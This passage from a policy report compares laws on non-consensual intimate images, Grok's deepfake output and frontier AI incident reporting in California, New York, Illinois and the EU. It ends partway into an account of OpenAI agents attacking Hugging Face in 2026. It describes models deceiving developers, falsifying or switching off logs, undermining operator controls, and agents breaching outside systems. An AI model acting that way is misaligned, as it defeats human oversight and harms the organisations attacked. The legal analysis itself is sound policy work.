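Miers calls non-consensual intimate imagery a serious harm and the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Cole reports that free speech advocates, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, fear that the 48-hour limit will lead to misuse and censorship. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, described the likely result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers who publish their own images, and political speech that the administration dislikes. A hostile stranger could impersonate a sex worker and report her pictures, and a platform with thousands of requests and two days to answer might delete them without checking.

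Platforms have good reason to remove such images quickly even when the claim is uncertain. Li and colleagues cite research that online posts peak within about 30 hours, so a platform that waited to hear from the poster would often act too late. Losing a lawful picture for a few days is also usually less harmful than exposing a real victim for a few more days. But these reasons don't support permanent removal. A platform could take the image down at once and let the user object afterwards, as the DSA allows.

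The DMCA's counter-notice would be a poor model for this, because the two sides exchange names and addresses, which could put a victim in contact with her abuser. With an appeal to the platform or an independent body, the sex worker could show that the pictures were hers without either side learning where the other lives.

End-to-end encryption raises a different problem because only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot look at a reported picture or search for copies. The Act includes messages in what it describes as users' content and exempts e-mail, but it does not mention encrypted services. The FTC's guide lists messaging platforms as covered and makes no exception for encrypted ones. A company that feared penalties might weaken its encryption or scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent.

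The Act's wording gives such companies a defence. They need only make "reasonable efforts" to find copies they know about, and the FTC can penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply". A company could argue that it does not know about images it cannot see, and that a private chat is not a forum. These arguments are sensible, but no court appears to have ruled on them, and a cautious company may not want to be the first to test them. The FTC could remove most of the legal risk by saying in its guidance that companies do not have to break their own encryption.

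Pfefferkorn also expects political favouritism. She told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences, while those in a weaker position would rush to show that they were trying to comply. President Trump encouraged such fears when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The Act covers only intimate images, not criticism or ordinary satire, so it gives him less scope for this than his remark suggests. But a platform that deletes before checking could still remove material that the Act does not cover.

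There is not yet enough evidence to confirm or refute the charge of favouritism. X received the same reminder as 14 other companies, and no platform is known to have been penalised, so there is no penalty to compare with X's treatment. Publishing complaint figures for each platform would make favouritism easier to detect, because outsiders could see whether the FTC had acted against the companies with the most complaints.

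Even a well-enforced removal law leaves much of the work to victims. Li told Hindi that survivors must still search for the images, document and report them, and start again when they appear on another site. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* describes the existing reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

The duty to remove copies should help with part of this. In trial runs for their audit, Li and colleagues found that when X removed one copy of an image after a copyright report, it left an identical copy online, even on the same account. Platforms can find copies by hashing, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint that can be compared with others. But an edited picture can often get past this check, and it is no longer an identical copy. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that parts of the duty to find copies remain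 uncertain. The FTC's guide recommends that platforms share fingerprints with services such as StopNCII.org, so that other companies can block the same image. The Act does not require this, so a victim may still have to contact every site separately.

### Grok and images made by the platform's own AI

The Act was written for platforms that host what other people post. Around the start of January 2026, the images came from an AI system belonging to the platform's owner. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. It did so publicly on X, according to Techdirt, a technology policy blog. Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his own face on a bikini picture. After journalists pointed out that some of the images showed children, he announced that people who misused Grok would "suffer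 consequences". Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. People have also sued the company over the images.

The 48-hour duty did not yet apply in January, and it would have covered only some of the fake images if it had. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an earlier federal law that covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini probably falls outside it. A fake nude would qualify if it looked real. If the woman asked X to remove it, X would have to do so whether a person or Grok had made it.

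Grok could still make another picture after that one was removed. A user could ask for a new version every minute, each with a different pose or background, so none would be an identical copy of the one before. The woman would have to find and report each of them. The effective remedy is to change the model or block the feature, which protects everyone at once, but the Act requires neither. It also does not require the company to tell an authority that its system has started producing such images.

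The criminal part is also an awkward fit because it punishes publishing an image, not making one. When a user asks Grok for a fake nude and the picture appears in a public reply, prosecutors would have to decide who "knowingly" published it. The user knew what the picture would show, but Grok posted it. xAI ran the system but may not have known about that particular picture. If Grok sent the image privately and the user never shared it, there might be no publication. A separate Grok app that works this way might also not count as a forum for users' content. The removal duty would then apply only if the app regularly made such images available.

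Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself. In July 2026, xAI sued on free speech grounds to block the law. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemned the tools and Grok's part in the trend, but argued that the ban was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

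## Australia and the United Kingdom: removal through a regulator

Under the DMCA, the DSA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a complaint goes to the company, which decides whether it is justified. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 also lets a victim complain to a public official, the eSafety Commissioner, who judges the complaint and can order the material removed. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, supervises how platforms handle complaints but leaves the platforms to decide on each image.

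### How a complaint reaches a platform in Australia

Suppose a nurse in Perth discovers that a former partner has posted a nude photograph of her on a forum. She can report it to the Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, whose staff check whether the Act covers the image and whether she consented to its publication. eSafety can then tell the forum about the complaint informally or issue a formal removal notice. A formal notice gives the recipient 24 hours to take the image down, unless eSafety allows longer, and ignoring it can lead to a civil penalty. The 24 hours start when eSafety gives the notice, so the time it spends on the complaint beforehand does not count.

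eSafety very rarely uses formal notices. The figures below, for the year to June 2025, come from eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request.

| Subject | Complaints | Complaints that met the legal threshold | Informal notifications | Formal removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 6,279 | 4,636 | 775 | 1 |
| Cyber-abuse of adults | 3,642 | 123 | 219 | 6 |
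| Cyberbullying of children | 3,406 | 1,389 | 806 | 2 |
| Illegal or restricted content | 19,800 | Not given | 1,217 | 8 |

In the following six months, eSafety received another 3,930 complaints about intimate images. It sent 574 informal notifications about such images and no removal notices.

eSafety used to call the notifications "informal requests". It changed the name to make clear that they do not direct platforms to act, according to eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026). A platform can ignore one without penalty, but it knows that a binding notice may follow. That threat may explain why eSafety issues so few formal notices. The figures can't confirm this, because they do not include how many images platforms removed after a notification, or how quickly.

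They are better evidence that official screening filters out weak complaints. Only about 3% of complaints about the abuse of adults met the legal threshold. If all 3,642 had gone straight to platforms facing a short deadline and a large penalty, the platforms would probably have removed too much. Screening matters less for intimate images, because about 74% of those complaints met the threshold. For these, a regulator's main benefit may be practical help. In IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of intimate image abuse in the UK, says many victims cannot even find where to report an image.

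A weakness of the informal route is that an author has no formal order to challenge if a platform deletes a lawful post after hearing from a government office. eSafety sent 219 notifications about the abuse of adults, although only 123 complaints met the threshold. One complaint can concern several posts, which may explain some of the difference, but some of the notifications may have concerned lawful material.

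Screening also needs staff. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, complaints across the four categories rose by 27%, to about 33,000, while informal notifications fell by more than half, from 6,320 to 3,017. A shortage of staff could explain this, but so could a change in what people complain about. eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, and a platform has nothing to take down when a blackmailer has only threatened to publish an image.

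Complaints could also rise well above their present number. The British charity SWGfL suggests that over 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year, according to Ofcom (2026). If one in ten complained to an office like eSafety, it would receive almost 37,000 complaints a year, nearly six times the number eSafety received about intimate images in 2024–25.

### When the recipient refuses

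Anthony Rotondo made and posted 12 pornographic deepfakes of six Australian women between late 2022 and October 2023, according to ACS's *Australian man fined 350k for making AI deepfakes*. He did not comply with a removal notice, and two of the images stayed online for almost a year. Days after receiving removal orders, he forwarded the documents to eSafety's staff and 49 other email addresses, including media outlets, according to Women's Agenda's *Anthony Rotondo finded $343,500 for deepfake image abuse*.

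eSafety sued him in October 2023. By December he had admitted contempt of court for disobeying orders to remove the material, as Derrington (2023), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)*, records. He eventually gave investigators his password, and they deleted the images themselves. The court's final judgment, Longbottom (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, came almost two years after the case began. The penalty was A$343,500 plus costs, the first in Australia for sharing deepfakes. It may deter other people, but it came far too late to limit the harm to these six women.

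Australia also regulates the tools that make such images. In June 2025, eSafety (2025) warned the makers and hosts of apps for generating nude images that each breach of new mandatory standards could bring a fine of up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), the providers of both X and Grok must have systems to detect, remove and deter unlawful material, including AI-generated material. eSafety sought information from both companies after the reports about Grok.

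Getting reliable information from a company can require going to court. eSafety addressed a notice to Twitter, Inc., which then merged with X Corp, and an appeal court had to consider whether the notice bound X Corp. X Corp later admitted, in a penalty case described by Justice Wheelahan of the Federal Court, that it had not prepared its response in the required manner.

### The UK's 48-hour rule

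The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove any illegal content swiftly once they know about it. These duties took effect in March 2025 and cover intimate image abuse. In February 2026 the government said it would add a 48-hour limit for removing such images. Parliament put the limit into section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which has been in force since 29 June.

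If the nurse lived in Leeds, she would report the photograph to the forum. Her report would have to identify the image, give her contact details and declare that someone had shared it without her consent. She would also have to declare that she was the person shown, or was acting for that person, and that the report was true to the best of her knowledge and made in good faith. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which described the draft in March, did not list the good-faith declaration among the requirements. The forum would have to remove the image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours of receiving the report. Search engines have a matching duty to keep people from encountering a reported image in their results.

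The deadline is the same as in the US law, but the UK rule gives platforms more room to check a claim. A platform does not have to remove an image if it considers the image is not unlawful intimate content, or that the complainant is neither the person shown nor acting for that person. The duty is to run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so one late removal is not necessarily a breach. Both features should reduce over-removal. They could also let a careless platform reject valid reports, so the Act gives people who report an image access to a faster complaints procedure, which is not available to the person who posted it.

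The UK rule also covers copies that the platform identifies as "substantially the same", whereas the US law covers only identical ones. The UK rule should therefore cover a cropped picture, although the platform still has to find it.

Basha asked why the limit was not 24 or even 12 hours. A large company could probably manage 24, since X averaged about 20 hours for copyright reports in the 2024 audit. A small forum would find it harder, especially if it had to check who was complaining.

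Platforms already have to follow the rule, but Ofcom has not finished its guidance on how to comply. It was consulting on the subject in late November 2026 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images*). If Ofcom makes a final decision that a company has broken its duties, it can order the company to take specific steps. The company commits a crime if it has no reasonable excuse for failing to take a step that concerns intimate images.

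The UK could move closer to the Australian model. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can now name trusted flaggers to report intimate images and help platforms judge them. They can also set up an official register of such images and require platforms to remove whatever is on it, with penalties of up to £3 million. A victim's claim could then come with an independent assessment, without a government office handling every complaint.

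Since 29 June, the Crime and Policing Act has also made it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Taking all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images is a defence, which should protect a developer whose general image tool has strong safeguards.

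### Ofcom's investigation into X and Grok

Ofcom contacted X about Grok's images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, which makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, as Digital Policy Alert records. Osborne Clarke explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and does not generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate X because people were sharing the images on a social network. The 2026 Act allows ministers to extend the duties to AI services, but until they do, Ofcom may have no power over a chatbot that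 causes similar harm in private conversations. eSafety, by contrast, considers that Grok's provider already has duties under Australian rules.

In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok over two months, using accounts Ofcom controlled. Such tests can uncover problems a company has not reported. By October, Ofcom had found that, under certain conditions, accounts with no proof of age could still open age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had made no provisional finding on whether X broke the law.

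X therefore made both known changes long before any ruling, much as Telegram had acted in Germany after an informal meeting. The January change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone, because X was also under intense public criticism. But the case suggests that a regulator can be useful in an emergency even if its formal procedure is slow.

### StopNCII: blocking copies without sharing the image

SWGfL runs StopNCII.org, a service that can stop an image from spreading before anyone has posted it. A victim selects the image on her phone or computer, and software turns it into a hash, or digital fingerprint. StopNCII receives only the hash, so she does not have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms compare the hash with the images on their services, so one submission can protect her on several platforms.

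A hash doesn't show whether the person pictured consented, so someone could submit one for a lawful picture they wanted to suppress. Ofcom's codes provide some protection, because a platform that finds a match is supposed to judge whether the image is illegal. StopNCII also can't help when the victim has never seen the image or when a site doesn't use its hashes.

Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended that certain platforms use hash matching. Platforms that do not use it must be able to show that other measures work equally well. Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October. Several were installing StopNCII's system, and several had blocked visitors from the UK, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Ofcom also opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites. Blocking UK visitors may satisfy British law,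 but the victim's image can remain visible in other countries.

### Fines that companies do not pay

*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the head of Ofcom's online safety work to a House of Lords committee, reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures show how well Ofcom collects fines, not how well platforms remove intimate images. In September, for instance, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information (Ofcom, 2026).

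Griffiths explains that most of Ofcom's early cases involved small, risky services based overseas. Some had deliberately registered in places that require companies to disclose little, and foreign courts may not recognise a British judgment. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, since they usually have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue. That is plausible, but it does little to help someone whose picture is on a small foreign site.

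In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or make internet providers block it. It can do this only while the site is breaking its duties, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. A site can therefore avoid a court order by blocking UK visitors, even if it leaves its fine unpaid and could easily reopen to the UK later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders against companies that do not pay, and orders that extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. Because the court process would still be slow, Griffiths also raised the idea of letting Ofcom itself require temporary action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

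## What frontier AI incident laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The EU's AI Act uses a different definition and sets no fixed deadline for the most capable models, so a voluntary code sets deadlines instead. Congress has not passed an incident law for frontier developers.

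### The four kinds of critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.
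- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and the event must demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a material and foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or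 theft. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and sell them, the developer has nothing to report under the weights category unless someone is injured, however dangerous the buyer. Suppose the stolen model then takes $40 million from bank accounts without human direction. Nobody has suffered bodily injury, and the loss is far below $1 billion, so the catastrophic risk has probably not materialised either. A regulator could argue that it has materialised in part, because the model did one of the things the statute lists and caused some harm. The statute is unclear on this point, but the narrower reading seems more natural.

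California's whistleblower chapter defines incidents more broadly, to include interference with model weights that causes property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. It doesn't expand what a developer must report.

### Why three of the four need harm

The explanation is partly political. Governor Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory bills failed in other states too, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

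A harm requirement also has practical advantages. Officials can verify a death more easily than a danger, the company has less room to dispute whether the event qualifies, and there will be few reports. But the requirement fits poorly with one of SB 53's stated aims, which is to let the government respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. The government would receive a report only after a capability had already caused harm. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California must still ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Deaths and injuries will hopefully be rare, so a state that receives reports mainly about them would collect very little evidence in most years.

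Deception is the one category that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. Because harm isn't required, the category has several other limits to keep out everyday failures.

If a coding agent switches off a log that is slowing it down and tells its developer, it has subverted monitoring without deceiving anyone. Writing false entries to hide the gap would be deception. The deception must also be against the developer, so a model that deceives only a customer falls outside this category.

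The setting matters because developers test for deception by deliberately giving models a motive and an opportunity to deceive. If any deception in these tests could be reportable, a company could reduce its reports by testing less. The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, so a developer could still have to report a model that falsifies its logs during an ordinary test of programming skill.

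The link to catastrophic risk excludes trivial lies. A model that falsely claims to have checked its code is deceiving its developer, but this hardly changes the chance of 50 deaths. Harder cases will depend on what counts as a "material" increase in risk, for which the law gives no baseline or amount. Suppose engineers had put a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and revised it to 1 in 10,000 because of the falsified logs. The estimated risk is ten times as large but still only 0.01%. One company might report this and another might not, and both would be relying on rough guesses. This problem arose in practice in 2026.

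### What California receives

A developer must file the ordinary report within 15 days of discovering an incident. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the cause, the number of people affected, or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

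SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has given a man workable instructions for a nerve agent, and that he has bought the ingredients. Nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so the event fits none of the four categories of critical safety incident, and SB 53 would not require the developer to call the police. The rule therefore mainly covers disasters already under way and cases of deception. The DSA's duty to alert the police, by contrast, extends to crimes that are likely to happen.

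It is also unclear whether a developer that makes an urgent call to the police within 24 hours must still report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The statute only makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a cautious developer would do both.

The California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The Office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The reports are exempt from the public records law because the Legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety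 or compromise the response to an incident.

California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first anonymised annual summary. The Office must send the summary to the Legislature and the Governor, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, even anonymised details might identify the company, so the summary could contain very little detail.

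Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliated companies had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold therefore must report but can't be fined for failing to. New York and Illinois make the same distinction between large developers and others.

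### New York and Illinois: 72 hours from what?

New York's law was originally much stricter. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but removed an annual audit, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

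Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period starts when there is either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text of SB 315, uses only the reasonable belief standard.

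The difference could matter if a company investigates slowly. Suppose an engineer finds suspicious logs on a Monday morning. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday the team has enough facts for a reasonable belief, but the company's lawyers don't make a formal determination until 9 a.m. on Friday. In Illinois the report is due at 9 a.m. on Friday. In New York the company might claim that it has until the following Monday, because the law joins the two triggers with "or". The better reading is that whichever event comes first starts the clock, since otherwise a company could extend its deadline by delaying the determination. California's 15 days would run from discovery, so a report there would still be on time more than a week after the other two were due.

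New York's reports go to DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Cooley notes that the department already has experience with reports of cyber incidents. DIGIT opened its portal for developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

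New York's required report has the same four items as California's. The amending Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lets DIGIT write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident, a power California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. DIGIT could therefore ask for a cause and a list of repairs without new legislation. Large developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they file a statement of who owns them, with three named contacts for official inquiries, and pay towards DIGIT's costs. The first annual summary is due from 1 January 2028.

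A second bill, still a proposal, could take New York further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit computing resources.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The official reporting form also has an item on internal use, but the Act does not require developers to disclose it.

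Illinois kept the audit requirement that New York dropped. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and undergo an audit every year, as DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The duty to report incidents is not delayed until then. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, risk assessments and transparency, not the section on incident reports. But because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could still discover a missing report indirectly, by finding that the company failed to follow its own procedure. The state's first annual summary is due by 1 January 2029.

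### When a federal rule can stand in for a state one

New York can allow a developer to meet the state's incident reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. DIGIT must first adopt a regulation designating that document, whose reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The developer must then declare that it will follow the designated document. It must still send New York a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal authorities.

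If a developer chooses to comply through a designated federal standard, breaking that standard also breaks New York law. For example, if the standard allowed 48 hours to report an incident and the developer took 60, it would violate the RAISE Act even though it had met New York's own 72-hour deadline. Because a state can also designate guidance, guidance that is voluntary at the federal level could become binding on a developer that chooses this route.

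California has a similar provision but doesn't require copies, so a developer could report only to the federal government. The incident might then never appear in California's annual summary, which covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Illinois accepts a federal document only if it also requires independent audits, including audits of incident reporting, but a developer that follows such a document satisfies the whole Illinois Act.

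### The EU's binding duty and voluntary timetable

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025 these providers have had to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also report possible corrective measures, which the American states do not require, and inform national authorities where appropriate.

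A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is broader than the American one in most respects. A single death is enough, even without stolen weights, loss of control or a risk to 50 people. If recruitment software built on a general-purpose model systematically rejects applicants from an ethnic minority, that could also be a serious incident, and the state laws have no equivalent. But the EU definition covers only incidents that lead to one of the outcomes it lists, so a model that falsifies its developer's logs without causing any of them could trigger the three state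 laws but not the EU definition.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for companies that sign it. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonably likely causal link is enough to count as involvement.

| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report under the Code |
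|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | Within 5 days |
| Death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Within 15 days |

A theft of model weights can qualify for the five-day category before anyone is injured, a case the American laws leave out. The category goes beyond the outcomes listed in the AI Act, so it is less certain that a company that has not signed the Code would have to report such a theft.

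The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. For example, if a company learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death, its first report is due by 11 March. If it files on 11 March, updates are due by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July.

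Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, but companies choose whether to sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance, while non-signatories must use other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A non-signatory must still report without undue delay, but the AI Office would have to argue about what delay was undue. Eifert foresaw the same difficulty in Germany if the NetzDG lost its fixed deadlines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

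Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities once the rules for those systems apply. The Act itself sets the deadlines, which are generally 15 days, but ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. One event could therefore require two reports, one from the company that made the screening software and one from the developer of the model inside it.

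### The laws compared

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The table compares the incident duties in those laws with the EU's.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Article 55 |
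|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Can an event without harm qualify? | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Not under the Act; some security breaches under the Code |
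| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Trigger | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
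| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Updates and a final report under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
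| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | None under Article 55 |

### Voluntary federal practices and the bills in Congress

In October 2026, the US federal government moved towards incident reporting without passing a law. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Soon afterwards, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents.

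Under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that undermines the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. This is much broader than the deception category in state law. The agent need not deceive anyone or increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. For example, an agent that openly switches off its own log could qualify. The definition excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. The practices also define near-misses as events that stop short of a control incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. Developers should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a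 system.

Congress could require such reports, but no federal frontier AI bill had become law by early December 2026. Much of the argument is over whether a federal law should replace the state ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's analysis of a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that it must, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. According to Cooley, the White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws.

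A federal law could reduce duplicate incident reporting without overriding state laws, because all three states can already accept an equivalent federal duty in place of their own. If a federal law overrode the state laws without creating such a duty, American developers would be left with the voluntary practices and whatever process the White House task force designs.

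## How the incident laws handled the AI breaches of 2026

The first serious test of the incident laws came in the spring and summer of 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI began acting on other organisations' systems. An agent is a program that works through the many steps of a task on its own. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so only California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act could have required OpenAI to report these events to an AI regulator.

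| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | What authorities received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | June and July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office; California said its law required no report |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review of its own records | An email to an Australian agency on 10 September |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers, by early September | A report to the European Commission, though accounts conflict |
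| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, on 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |

Outsiders exposed three of the four incidents. They could because the agents had left traces on systems that OpenAI did not control. An agent that misbehaves entirely within a company's own systems leaves no such traces, so these cases can't show how many incidents outsiders miss.

### The attack on Hugging Face

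On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

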